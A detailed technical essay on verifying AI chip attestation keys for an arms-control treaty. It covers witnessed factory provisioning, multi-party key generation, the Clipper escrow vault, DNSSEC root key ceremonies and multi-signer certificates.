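Nobody can observe that a key hasn't been copied, so a witness has to examine the equipment that could make or keep a copy, starting with the software on the provisioning station. A dishonest station can display the correct hash while running something else, so she should read the storage with her own equipment. OpenTitan's appliance starts only signed software, which protects against outsiders but not against a chipmaker that controls the signing key, because the chipmaker can sign a version that saves the chips' keys. Both sides would have to examine the source code in advance, build the program separately and agree on the hash.

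The same applies to the provisioning software that the tester loads into the chip. That software runs while the chip creates its secrets, so a malicious version might send them out through the port that exports the public key. The HSM is harder to check because its internal software is often closed. A witness can record its model and serial number, look for signs that it has been opened, and check whether its settings allow anyone to export or back up keys.

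Tamper-evident seals show whether someone opened the equipment between shifts. Network isolation blocks the easiest way to send out copies, but not the hidden ways described above. CHIPS Alliance recommends an isolated manufacturing network for the certificate authority. OpenTitan's appliance normally connects to cloud services, but it has to store messages during network failures, so it could probably run disconnected for a shift and release its certificates afterwards.

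The chip's move out of test mode is also worth watching, because test and debug ports give deep access to it. Caliptra records the chip's stage of life in fuses, so a chip can move forward but never back:

| State | What happens | Can the debug port reach the processor core? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The chip arrives unprogrammed | No |
| Test unlocked | The factory tests the chip and writes the tokens for later steps | Yes |
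| Test locked | The factory closes debug access after testing | No |
| Manufacturing | The factory writes the seed and extracts the certificate request | Only after a separate unlock |
| Production | The chip goes into use | Only after an unlock authorized by a signature |
| Return (RMA) | The chip has reached the end of its working life | Yes |
| Scrap | The chip erases the secrets in its fuses | No |

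The witness would want evidence that nobody used the separate unlock during manufacturing and that every chip reached the production state before leaving the room. The factory also fuses in the public keys that authorize later debugging, so the two sides would need to know who holds the matching private keys and whether a debug session could reach the seed.

The log of serial numbers and public keys links the other parts of the process. OpenTitan's factories can record each chip's identifier at the wafer test and again at the package test, before the chip gets its certificate. A certificate may be false if its identifier appears in neither record. A dishonest factory could invent identifiers from the beginning, so someone also has to count the chips. Caliptra's fuses include a 16-byte field for an HSM identifier, which could link each chip to the machine that the witnesses sealed.

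### One witnessed shift

No published procedure covers a witnessed shift at an AI chip factory. The one below is reconstructed from the OpenTitan and Caliptra sequences and assumes that each chip generates its own key.

1. Before the shift, both sides agree on hashes for the appliance software, the tester program and the software that runs on the chip. They also agree on a list of approved equipment.
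2. Two witnesses compare the seals with photographs from the previous evening and check the serial numbers of the testers, appliance and HSM.
3. They read the appliance's storage with their own device and compare the hashes. The operator disconnects the outside network, and the witnesses trace and photograph the remaining cables.
4. Staff count the chips into the room. The witnesses take a copy of the identifiers recorded at the wafer test.
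5. The operator starts the line. Each chip makes its key and exports the public half, the HSM signs a certificate, and the tester moves the chip into the production state.
6. At times the factory cannot predict, the witnesses take 50 finished chips to their own reader. They have each chip sign a random number, check its certificate and read its state.
7. When a chip fails, the operator moves it to the scrap state in front of a witness. If the chip already has a certificate, the authority revokes it.
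8. After the last chip, the witnesses check that the finished and failed chips add up to the number that came in. They compare the certificates with the identifiers, search for duplicate public keys, and draw 50 certificates at random for which the factory must produce the chips.
9. Both sides sign a hash of the log and keep a copy of it. The witnesses inspect the certificate file before the operator releases it, then reseal the equipment.

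If the factory makes one million chips a year in 250 eight-hour shifts, it makes 4,000 chips per shift, or one every 7.2 seconds. If each chip spent three minutes in a socket, 25 sockets would have to run at once. Checking every chip by hand for five minutes would take 333 hours of work per shift, or 42 people. Two witnesses can manage the set-up, the samples and the records, but they cannot follow each key. A laptop can compare all 4,000 log entries in moments.

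The random draw of certificates would find large-scale fraud fairly quickly. If 40 of the 4,000 certificates were false, a draw of 50 would include at least one false certificate about 40% of the time. If the factory did this every day, the witnesses would have a 92% chance of catching it within five shifts. No such calculation is possible for copied keys, because a chip gives the right answer every time even if someone has copied its key.

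## Making a key from several parties' random numbers

A chip that generates its own key may use a rigged random number generator whose designer can predict its output, and neither witnesses nor statistical tests would reveal this. The usual remedy is to make the key from random numbers supplied by several parties who distrust each other, so that nobody can work out the key without knowing all of the numbers.

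### Why one honest number is enough

The simplest way to combine numbers is exclusive-or, written ⊕. It compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the chip supplies *X*, bloc A supplies *A* and bloc B supplies *B*, the key is

*K* = *X* ⊕ *A* ⊕ *B*.

For example, if the numbers are four bits long and the chip's designer works for bloc A, then A knows both *X*, say 0110, and its own number, 1100. Together they give 1010. If B's number is 1011, the key is 0001, but A doesn't know B's number. B picked it fairly from 16 possibilities, and each would give a different key: 0000 gives 1010, 0001 gives 1011, and so on up to 1111, which gives 0101. A therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the key, the same as if it knew nothing. With a few hundred bits instead of four, it would have practically no chance.

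This works only if the other numbers don't depend on B's. Suppose B announces 1011 first and A wants the key to be 1111. A knows that 0110 ⊕ 1011 is 1101, so it announces 0010, and the key comes out as 1111. A rigged chip could do the same by waiting for both blocs' numbers before choosing its own.

To prevent this, every party commits to its number before anyone reveals one. Each party hashes its number together with a second random string and gives the others the hash. Once everyone has done so, the parties reveal their numbers and strings and recompute each other's hashes. Nobody can switch to a different number, because they would have to find another input with the same hash. The random string stops the others from working out the number early. Without it, A could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one matched B's hash.

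A party can still refuse to reveal its number, or a chip can fake a malfunction, to avoid an unfavorable result. If the others started again each time, a cheat could choose the first ten bits of a key after about 1,000 attempts. A chip that fails partway through should therefore be scrapped.

B's number must also stay secret from A. If the two blocs read their numbers aloud, A cannot choose the key but can compute it, because it knows *X*, *A* and *B*. Throwing dice in front of both delegations would prevent the designer from relying only on a list of keys drawn up in advance, but a designer who also had a recording of the session could still work out the key. B's number must therefore reach the chip without passing through anything that A can read.

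### The vault at Mykotronx

The closest precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip held a secret 80-bit unit key that could unlock every call the chip encrypted. The government wanted to be able to rebuild this key when it had legal authority for a wiretap, and it wanted the public to believe that no single agency could do so. Two months before the announcement, FBI director Sessions (1993) wrote in *Clipper Encryption*, a briefing sent to the National Security Council, that the procedure had to be flawless and also create "a strong perception that it is faultless".

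Three days after the announcement, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *The Clipper Chip* (1993), described how the programming would work:

1. An agent from each of two escrow agencies, the bodies that would store the parts of the keys, enters a vault at Mykotronx, the company that designed the chip. The vault contains a laptop and equipment for programming chips.
2. One agent enters an 80-bit seed, *S*₁, into the laptop, and the other enters *S*₂.
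3. For each chip, the laptop pads the 30-bit serial number with a fixed 34-bit block to make *N*₁. It encrypts this under *S*₁, applies decryption under *S*₂, and encrypts the result under *S*₁ again. It does the same with two other fixed blocks.
4. The laptop joins the three 64-bit results into 192 bits. The first 80 bits are *U*₁, the next 80 are *U*₂, and it discards the rest. The unit key is *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂.
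5. The laptop writes the *U*₁ values, the *U*₂ values and the finished keys to three separate floppy disks. Each agent takes one of the disks with key parts, and the disk with the finished keys goes into the programming equipment.
6. After about 300 chips, the agents discard all information left in the vault and leave. They may also destroy the laptop.

In a variant, two people would supply the seeds and two others would carry the disks away.

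Step 3 mixes the seeds, and the exclusive-or in step 4 then splits the finished key so that each agency can store a part that is useless alone. The procedure in Denning's summary includes no commitments. An agent who saw the other's seed before choosing his own could not easily steer a chip towards a particular key, because he would have to search through 80-bit seeds for one that worked. But he could learn the keys without steering them, since anyone with both seeds could compute all 300.

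Mykotronx's chips were first programmed this way in October 1993, and by March 1994 the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had stored the key parts for 17,000 chips, according to Oldehoeft (1994), *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*. At 300 chips a session, that would be about 57 sessions.

The details had changed by June 1994, when the cryptographer Steve Bellovin posted Denning's answers to questions that he and others had sent her, in *a bit more information on key escrow*. Each agency now made its seed beforehand, on a computer with a smart card that used typed text and keystroke timing. Officers brought the seeds to the vault on floppy disks and typed in more arbitrary text there. Afterwards they erased the seeds and keys from the computer's memory and hard disk, and locked the hard disk in a safe inside the vault. They destroyed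 the seed disks or kept them in the same safe until they could.

### What the critics asked

The questioners called the seeds extremely sensitive, because a leak could expose the keys for an entire production run. A thief who had the seeds would not need to break into either agency. Denning replied that a leak could not expose the keys, because they also depended on the typed text and the method for computing them was classified. Neither reason is very reassuring. Text that people make up at a keyboard is much easier to guess than random bits, and a secret method gives no protection against the people who wrote it, who are the ones a rival would worry about most under a treaty.

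Denning said that the government had classified the method to avoid revealing principles for generating good keys. But Sessions' briefing had promised a system open to independent public verification, and outsiders could not verify a secret formula. Critics had the same complaint about Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls people asking why anyone should trust an unpublished algorithm that the National Security Agency had designed in secret. The agency published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

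The questioners also asked what happened to the seeds after a session. The answer covered the disks and the computer's memory, but the computer itself was the harder problem because both seeds, both key parts and every finished key passed through it. The agents could watch each other, but they could not see whether the computer followed the agreed formula or what else it stored. Destroying it would not have removed any copies it had already hidden in spare space on a disk that an agent carried out.

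Blaze found the chip's best-known flaw in its 16-bit checksum. A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a data field from which the government could recover the call's key. The chip used the checksum to check this field, and Blaze needed only about 65,000 tries to find a fake field that passed. A user could thus have the strong encryption without giving the government access. According to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, the project was defunct by 1996, and only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor, ever contained the chip.

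The work done in the vault seems to have added about $10 to the price of each chip, which would be a trivial part of the price of an AI chip. Crypto Museum gives the initial price as $16 for a blank chip and $26 for a programmed one. The sessions would be harder to scale. A factory making a million chips a year would need 3,333 sessions of 300 chips, or 13 every working day. Someone at the NIST workshop asked whether the agencies would still have to be present once the final production system was running, and the officials did not yet know.

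### A reversed purpose

In *Key Escrowing Today*, Denning and Smid say the system was meant to provide both strong communications security and authorized government access. Each agency therefore kept four copies of its key parts, two in its main safe and two in a backup safe. Anyone who combined the two agencies' parts could rebuild the key. This would defeat attestation, because every chip would leave the vault with a copied key.

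A treaty could keep the two rival agents and their separate random numbers, but the numbers should be combined inside the chip rather than in a laptop. Each chip should get fresh numbers, so that one pair of seeds would not reveal every key made in a session. The agents should leave with only public keys. Clipper's developers had considered a small step in this direction. A related chip, Capstone, had its own random number generator, and Denning wrote that future programming equipment might use that generator as one of the inputs.

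When the mixing happens inside the chip, the witness can put in her number but cannot see whether the chip uses it.

### Checking the public key

Elliptic-curve keys offer a way to check. Let the chip choose *x* and the witness *w*, and let the private key be their sum, *d* = *x* + *w*, modulo the curve's fixed prime. The sum has the same useful property as exclusive-or: if either number is random and independent of the other, so is the key. And because

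*Q* = *dG* = *xG* + *wG*,

a witness who receives *xG* can compute the public key that the chip ought to have, without learning *x* or *d*. As a toy example, suppose that the prime is 101, the chip picks 37 and the witness picks 85. The private key is 122 − 101 = 21. The witness sees only the point 37*G*, adds 85*G*, and gets 21*G*.

The order matters here too. If the designer wants the key to be 50 and the chip already knows that *w* is 85, the chip can claim to have picked 66, since 66 + 85 − 101 = 50, and the witness's sum would still come out right.

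Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues (2013), in *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation*, solved this for devices such as home routers. Surveys had found tens of thousands of devices on the internet with keys from a small pool of possible values, mostly because their random number generators started up badly. In the proposed remedy, an outside server called an entropy authority contributes to each key:

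1. The device picks *x* and another random number *t*, and sends the commitment *C* = *xG* + *tP*. Here *P* is a second public point, chosen so that nobody knows which multiple of *G* it is.
2. The authority sends a random number *w*.
3. The device computes *d* = *x* + *w* and sends the public key *Q*, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the *x* in its commitment. Such a proof convinces the authority without revealing *x*.
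4. The authority checks the proof and signs *Q*.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues prove that if the authority's number is random, the key is too, even when the device cheats. If the device's number is random, the authority learns nothing useful about the key.

An attacker can still learn a random key if the device's own numbers are predictable. Anyone who records the device's exchange with the authority can then recompute the device's steps and obtain *d*. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker does not observe this one exchange. That is plausible for a router in someone's home, but in a chip factory the exchange would normally run through the chipmaker's own tester. Encrypting *w* would not help, since the chip would have to make the decryption key from the same predictable numbers. The witness would have to connect her own machine directly to the chip, inside something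 like the shielded box from the witnessed shift.

A version with several authorities suits a treaty better. Each authority commits to a number and sends it to the device, which adds all these numbers to its own and proves to every authority that it has done so. If at least one authority is honest and nobody eavesdrops on its communication with the device, the key is unpredictable even to an attacker who controls all the other authorities. Each bloc could bring a machine to act as an authority.

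Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues do not try to protect against a device built to work against its owner, since such a device could publish its key. Their protocol also cannot stop a manufacturer from running it once and installing the same key in many devices. A dishonest chipmaker could run the protocol on a laptop and then inject the key into a chip. The authority's signature shows that *w* is part of the key, but not that the key exists only in the chip.

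### A token that its browser does not trust

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) deals with a more hostile device, a USB security token in which someone may have planted a backdoor. People plug these tokens into a computer to log in to websites. The token signs a challenge from the site, and the user's browser passes the messages between them. In *True2F*, the browser also polices the token. For an AI chip, the witness's machine would take the browser's place.

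This time the outsider commits first:

1. The browser picks *w* and a random string and sends a hash of the two.
2. The token picks *x* and sends the point *xG*.
3. The browser reveals *w* and the string, and computes the public key *Q* = *xG* + *wG* for itself.
4. The token checks the hash and takes *d* = *x* + *w* as its private key.

The token cannot choose *x* to suit *w*, because it has seen only a hash when it sends *xG*, and only one *x* matches that point. This removes the need for a zero-knowledge proof. The token does one elliptic-curve multiplication, compared with at least three in the earlier protocol. If the token ignores *w* and keeps some other key, its signatures will not verify against *Q*. A witness could detect this immediately by having the chip sign a fresh random number.

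The same steps can stop a chip from leaking its key through a rigged *k*, the random number in each ECDSA signature. The token and the browser generate *k* together, so that the token knows *k* and the browser knows only *kG*. When the signature (*r*, *s*) arrives, the browser checks that *r* is the horizontal coordinate of *kG*. The signature (*r*, −*s*) is equally valid, so the token could leak a bit by choosing which of the two to send. To prevent this, the browser releases one of them at random.

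The measured costs are small, even on weak hardware:

| Task | Ordinary time | With joint randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Home router makes a 224-bit key, authority on the local network (Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues) | 0.35 s | 0.98 s |
| The same, authority reached over the internet | 0.35 s | 1.54 s |
| Workstation makes the same kind of key, authority on the local network | 0.003 s | 0.052 s |
| USB token registers with a website (Dauterman and colleagues) | 0.064 s | 0.109 s |
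| USB token signs a login | 0.023 s | 0.057 s |

The router cost $70, and the token's processor ran at 24 MHz. An extra second hardly matters for a chip that sits in a factory socket for three minutes. An entropy authority needs less than one second of processor time per key, so it could handle a 4,000-chip shift in a little over an hour of computing.

Outsiders pointed out an error in the first published version of Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' elliptic-curve protocol and another in a proof in *True2F*, and both teams corrected their mistakes. Outsiders could find these errors because both teams had published their methods, whereas Clipper's formula was classified.

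### What an AI chip would need

Neither team considered AI chips, so what follows is inference. The chip would have to generate its own number and run the exchange before anyone burned the key into its fuses. The H100's fuses hold the private key itself, according to Nertney, so a similar chip could store the sum *d* directly. Caliptra's design is less convenient because the chip derives its key from a seed. If the chip mixed the witness's number into the seed, her simple check on *Q* would no longer work. The designers would have to store *d* separately or use a much slower zero-knowledge proof.

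The witness's machine would also have to take part in making every key. A sample of 50 chips per shift is enough to look for false certificates, but if the machine took part only for those chips, every other chip would make its key from its own random number alone. If 25 sockets ran at once, each would need a direct connection to a machine from each bloc, and the factory would want to inspect those machines before connecting them to its chips. The machines should erase each *w* after use. A stolen *w* is useless on its own, but a designer who can predict *x* could combine the two to work out the key.

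Later signatures are harder to protect. In an attestation, the official could help choose *k*, as the browser does, but her messages would travel through a data centre that her rival controls. If the rival's designers could predict the chip's share of *k* and read hers on the network, they could work out both *k* and the device key. To prevent this, she would have to encrypt her share for the chip. Dauterman and colleagues note that the problem does not arise with signature schemes that allow only one valid signature per message, such as BLS, so a new chip might do better to use one of those. They leave quantum-resistant signatures to future work.

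A failed exchange could also lead to a dispute. If the witness's machine reports that a chip broke the rules, she cannot prove to a third party that the chip was at fault rather than her machine. Dauterman and colleagues list such a proof as an open problem.

A token could still leak information through how long it takes to answer, or by failing to answer at a chosen moment. Such failures can reveal roughly log₂(*T* + 1) bits over *T* uses, or about 10 bits in 1,000 uses, and Dauterman and colleagues advise users to throw away a token that fails even once. They do not try to stop a token from revealing all its secrets when someone holding it sends a particular "magic input". An AI chip with such a backdoor could generate its key properly with both blocs' numbers, pass every check in the factory, and then reveal the key in the data centre to an owner who knew what to send.

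## What the DNSSEC root key ceremonies show

A factory makes thousands of device keys, so nobody can give each one much attention. The authority at the top of the certificate chain needs only one key, and the parties to a treaty could spend a whole day on it. The internet's naming system already works this way, with a small group meeting on camera about four times a year to use a single key.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that nobody can substitute a false address unnoticed. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. For each of these domains that uses DNSSEC, the root zone contains a hash of the domain's key. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, signs it with a zone key. The root key signs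 only a small set of keys, which includes Verisign's. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, have the public half of the root key installed in advance. Verisign's key corresponds to an issuing authority in NVIDIA's hierarchy.

An affiliate of ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key as part of a set of duties known as IANA. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the current rules. KSK stands for "key signing key", the technical name for the root key.

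### An afternoon in El Segundo

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the ceremony of 12 August 2026 at a secure site in El Segundo, California. The ceremony was scheduled to last four hours, and the group had to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old HSMs.

At least seven people in trusted roles have to take part in each ceremony. Four are insiders: a ceremony administrator who runs the event, an internal witness who records it, and two safe controllers who each open one safe. The other three are Crypto Officers, who are volunteers from the technical community. Nobody may hold more than one role.

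The steps below come from the practice statement, CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) and an early script in ICANN's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts*. Some details may have changed since.

1. The administrator and the internal witness enter the safe room together, since neither can get in alone. One controller opens the safe that holds the equipment, and the other opens the safe that holds the officers' deposit boxes.
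2. Each officer opens a box with a metal key, while the administrator turns a second key in the same door. The officer takes out a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.
3. The administrator computes the hash of the disc that will start the laptop and compares it with the hash ICANN has published. If they differ, the ceremony ends.
4. The laptop starts from the disc, which nobody can write to. One cable connects it to the HSM, and another records the HSM's messages. The officers' cards activate the HSM.
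5. The administrator plugs in a USB drive with Verisign's request. The signing program checks the request and displays the dates and short identifiers of the keys in it. A Verisign representative reads aloud the hash of the request the company prepared, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen.
6. If nobody objects, the HSM signs. The signed keys go to Verisign, and the cards and the HSM go back into the safes in new bags.

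The script has a line for each step, which the internal witness initials and marks with the time. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a regular participant, describes ICANN staff working in an inner secure zone at the other site while the outsiders watch. The work is slow. One ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours and had a 54-page script, according to slides by Filip, who has taken part.

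Signing takes very little of that time. The file names of the August logs show that the HSM's log began at 2:12 p.m. and the signing program ran four times between 3:01 and 3:17. Judging by those names, the first run prepared signatures for a change of root key planned for October, and the other three would have let the operators postpone or reverse the change without calling everyone back.

The public can follow nearly all of each ceremony. IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live and admits a few observers (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, 2025). For the August ceremony, it also published the script with the witness's notes, footage from three cameras, the logs and the laptop's entire operating system. Foley's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials* (2026) announced the files from the February ceremony eight days after it took place.

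### What each person can unlock

The whole signing key is inside the HSM, and the officers have only the means to activate it, not shares of the key. The smartcards they use stay in deposit boxes, and the officers take home only the metal keys to those boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) specifies that the administrator's guard key must also turn in the lock.

A separate group of seven, the Recovery Key Share Holders, comes closer to sharing the signing key. Each holds a share of the storage master key, which encrypts the signing key's backups. Any five of them could rebuild the master key, and an HSM could then restore the signing key from a backup.

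| Role | How many must take part | What they can unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | One | The safe room, together with the witness; one of the two locks on each deposit box |
| Internal witness | One | The safe room, together with the administrator |
| Safe controller, equipment | One of two | The safe with the HSMs |
| Safe controller, credentials | One of two | The safe with the deposit boxes |
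| Crypto Officer | Three of the site's seven | A deposit box with a card that helps activate the HSM |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Five of seven, for recovery only | The encryption on the backups |

IANA calculates that these combinations leave less than a one in a million chance of a dishonest group, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to reproduce roughly for the activation of an HSM. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is the sum of

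C(7, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(7−*i*)

for *i* from 3 to 7, where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of seven. That comes to about 0.0038. The chance that at least one of two controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and this has to happen for both safes. With one administrator and one witness at 0.05 each, the product is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009,

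or about one in 11 million.

The multiplication is valid only if people turn dishonest independently, but Baker and colleagues warned that a government could order them to cheat together. If the United States could direct the four insiders, the officers would be the only safeguard, and the chance of collusion would rise to about one in 270. If it could also direct three of the officers, no protection would remain. A treaty body would therefore have to count blocs rather than individuals, and require at least one officer whom neither government could order to cooperate with the other side.

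Even then, the officer could not block a signing by withholding the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers what to do if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. Staff may ask the officers to send their keys by courier. If that fails, staff may drill open the deposit boxes on camera. This rule is sensible for the internet, because once the signatures expired, resolvers that check them would reject every answer that depended on them. But it also lets whoever controls the building sign without the officers. Under a treaty, the host state could do the same without recording it.

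### Ten years of delays and repairs

ICANN had planned to replace the original root key, in use since 2010, on 11 October 2017, but postponed the change because it could not tell how many resolvers would reject the new key. Resolvers can report which root keys they trust, but according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018), the signals reaching the root servers were confusing. ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018. The internet community had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify going back to the old key, and ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported that the few problems were far below that threshold.

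In February 2020 the lock on one of the El Segundo safes failed shortly before a ceremony. The officers had already travelled there, but nobody could reach the equipment. IANA postponed the ceremony for a few days while locksmiths drilled the safe open. The delay did no harm, because the group signs each quarter's keys weeks ahead.

The pandemic then caused a much longer disruption. In April 2020 officers sent their metal keys to California and watched over a video link while staff opened the boxes. The group produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it could skip some later meetings. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, dates the return to face-to-face ceremonies to 2022. For about two years, then, the outsiders mainly lent their keys and watched a screen. They could still follow the script and compare hashes, but they could not pick up a bag and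 examine its seal. An inspector from a rival state would be unlikely to accept this arrangement, even if volunteers who trust ICANN fairly well might.

The pandemic and then aging hardware also delayed the second change of key. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were reaching the end of their supported life. According to ICANN, moving to new HSMs required a new key, which IANA generated in 2024. The plan was to create it at one site in the spring and copy it to the other in the autumn, according to *DNSSEC root KSK rollover restarted*, an announcement by the Dutch domain registry SIDN. IANA staff destroyed old HSMs at both sites in 2026, two in April (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026) and two more in El Segundo in August.

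A treaty root key would face the same problem, because the agreement might well outlast its first HSM. The replacement would need as much scrutiny as the original. When IANA prepared to add a backup HSM in February 2026, it held a separate acceptance test. It published the test's script and three more video recordings with *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

The root key changed for the second time on 11 October 2026. IANA had put the new public key into the root zone 21 months earlier, on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves start to trust a new key after seeing it there for 30 days, and more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had accepted it before the change. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports of some affected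 systems and was still assessing them.

A few of the failures are public. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, describes an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, so messages got stuck. Another user had a router whose firmware contained only the old key. According to the newsletter, there were no complaints on the main mailing list for DNS operators in the first two days. The old key will stay in the root zone, unused, until ICANN revokes it on 11 January 2027.

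A treaty's root key should be easier to change than the DNSSEC root key. The DNSSEC change had to reach millions of machines whose owners may never have heard of the root key, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to update only the software their own officials use to check attestations. The chips could keep their device certificates, because a factory's signing machine issued them and only that machine's certificate would need a signature from the new root key.

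### A root key for a treaty

A treaty body's root key would serve much the same purpose as the DNSSEC root key. It would sign certificates for the signing machines at chip factories, and those machines would sign the chips' certificates. If the treaty covered five factories with four machines each, each quarterly ceremony would involve signing 20 certificates. None of the published proposals for AI chips describes such a ceremony, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

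Chip certificate ceremonies could use the practice of reading hashes aloud almost unchanged. Inspectors at a factory would watch a new signing machine create its key. They would then write down the hash of the public key and seal the machine. One of them would bring the hash to the ceremony on paper and read it aloud, as Verisign's representative does. If the chipmaker had substituted a key from another machine, the hashes would differ. Each delegation could also take the finished certificates home and check them on its own computers before anyone used them.

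A compromised laptop could still send the HSM an extra signing request and hide the resulting signature on the USB drive. The disc, the HSM's separate log and the sealed bags matter because of this risk. IANA publishes the laptop's operating system so that anyone can examine it, and rival states would want to do the same with the one used in a ceremony for chip certificates.

The ceremony confirms whose key the root is signing, but not how well the owner protects the private half. For the internet, that depends on Verisign, which publishes its own rules for the zone key (Verisign, 2024). IANA also bars anyone with access to the root key from having a role in access to Verisign's key. A treaty could copy that separation, but it would still need people at the factories to check what the signing machines do between ceremonies.

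Expiry dates would give the treaty body some control over the factories. If each factory machine's certificate lasted one quarter, the body could withdraw its approval by not signing the next one. DNSSEC also relies on short-lived signatures, but the comparison is imperfect because a resolver ignores an expired signature, whereas a chip needs a certificate that stays valid for years. A machine whose approval ended in March could keep signing device certificates in April and date them February. The official who checks a chip would therefore need separate proof of when its certificate was made, such as the log that both sides sign at the end of each witnessed shift.

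The length of the approval also affects whether a disruption stops the factories. If certificates lasted three months, a broken safe would be harmless as long as the body signed a few weeks early, but a pandemic could stop every factory. Nine-month certificates would have kept the factories running through the first part of 2020, but they would also have left a dishonest factory approved for up to nine months.

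A ceremony held four times a year could sign for the chips directly, without signing machines in between, but only in batches, because a single factory might finish thousands of chips in a shift. The group could sign a single hash of a whole quarter's public keys, perhaps 250,000 of them. Some chips would then wait three months for a certificate.

The wait might be tolerable, but the signature would add little. In a DNSSEC ceremony, the witnesses need to know whether the request contains the keys Verisign sent, and a Verisign representative is in the room to confirm it. A list of 250,000 chip keys could match the factory's records and still include copied keys, and reading its hash aloud would not reveal them.

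The root HSM has the same weakness, because nobody at the ceremony can tell whether the vendor can predict the key. The internet community accepts this, but a rival state probably would not. However, since the two blocs would have only one key to make, they could take precautions that would be impractical for a million chips. Each could contribute a random number to the key, as in *True2F*. They could also buy 20 HSMs of the same model, choose two by lot and take the others apart.

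They would need to choose the signature scheme carefully too. The internet's root key uses RSA. In the form DNSSEC uses, each message has only one valid signature under a given key, so a rigged HSM cannot hide anything in it. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. ECDSA would bring back the possible leak through *k*, in signatures that anyone can download, so a treaty body that chose it would want both blocs to help generate *k*.

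The choice of sites is the hardest part of the DNSSEC ceremonies to transfer to AI chips. Both root key sites are in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, so that a fire or an earthquake at one would not destroy the only copy of the key. A treaty body would want a second site for the same reason. If it put one site in each bloc, each government would have a complete copy of the root key on its own territory, and months between ceremonies in which to attack the HSM that held it. A single site in a neutral country would avoid this, but one jammed lock or closed border could then hold up every factory. Having sites in both blocs would be safe only if no machine held the whole key.

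## How several parties can sign one certificate

If each bloc's site held only a share of the treaty's root key, neither government would have the complete key on its territory. A threshold signature makes this possible, because the shareholders can sign together without rebuilding the key. The same method could produce device certificates at a factory. Two simpler methods are to attach the parties' separate signatures to a certificate or to merge their signatures into one. The table compares the methods for a rule that requires two of three inspectorates to sign.

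| | Separate signatures | Merged signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate carries | One signature per signer | One signature and a list of absent signers | One ordinary signature |
| What the official's software needs | Every inspectorate's public key and a rule for counting signatures | The same, and a way to add public keys together | One public key |
| Can she see who signed? | Yes | Yes, from the list | Not from the signature |
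| What a thief gains from one key or share | That inspectorate's signature, which is not enough | The same | Nothing usable alone |

### Separate signatures

Each inspectorate signs the same certificate with its own private key, and the official's software verifies each signature separately. The inspectorates don't have to be online at the same time, and each can use the signature scheme it trusts most. That choice might matter to a state that is wary of foreign cryptographic standards because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that was standardized in the US and is widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

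The usual certificate format, X.509, has room for only one signature, so the co-signatures would go in a separate file that contains the certificate's hash. The file doesn't need to be secret, and the official verifies it herself, so she could download it from any server, as customers already do with NVIDIA's device certificates. The chip would need no changes, and existing software could ignore the file.

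An ECDSA signature on the H100's 384-bit curve is 96 bytes long, so signatures from three inspectorates would add 288 bytes to each certificate. That is a trivial amount, but thousands of signers would add hundreds of kilobytes.

If a thief steals one inspectorate's key, the others can revoke it and carry on. Certificates that relied on the stolen key would then need a signature from another inspectorate, so it is worth collecting all three signatures whenever possible, even if two are enough.

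### One merged signature

Schnorr signatures are easier to merge than ECDSA signatures. The signer picks a random number *k* and computes *R* = *kG*. A hash of *R*, the public key and the message gives a number *c*, called the challenge. The signature consists of *R* and

*z* = *k* + *cd*,

where *d* is the private key. Anyone can check that *zG* = *R* + *cQ*.

Several signers can add their results because the secrets appear only in a sum. Each signer publishes its own *R*ᵢ, and the signers compute one challenge, *c*, from the sum of the *R*ᵢ values. Each then returns *z*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *cd*ᵢ. The sum of the *z*ᵢ values is a valid signature for the sum of the signers' public keys.

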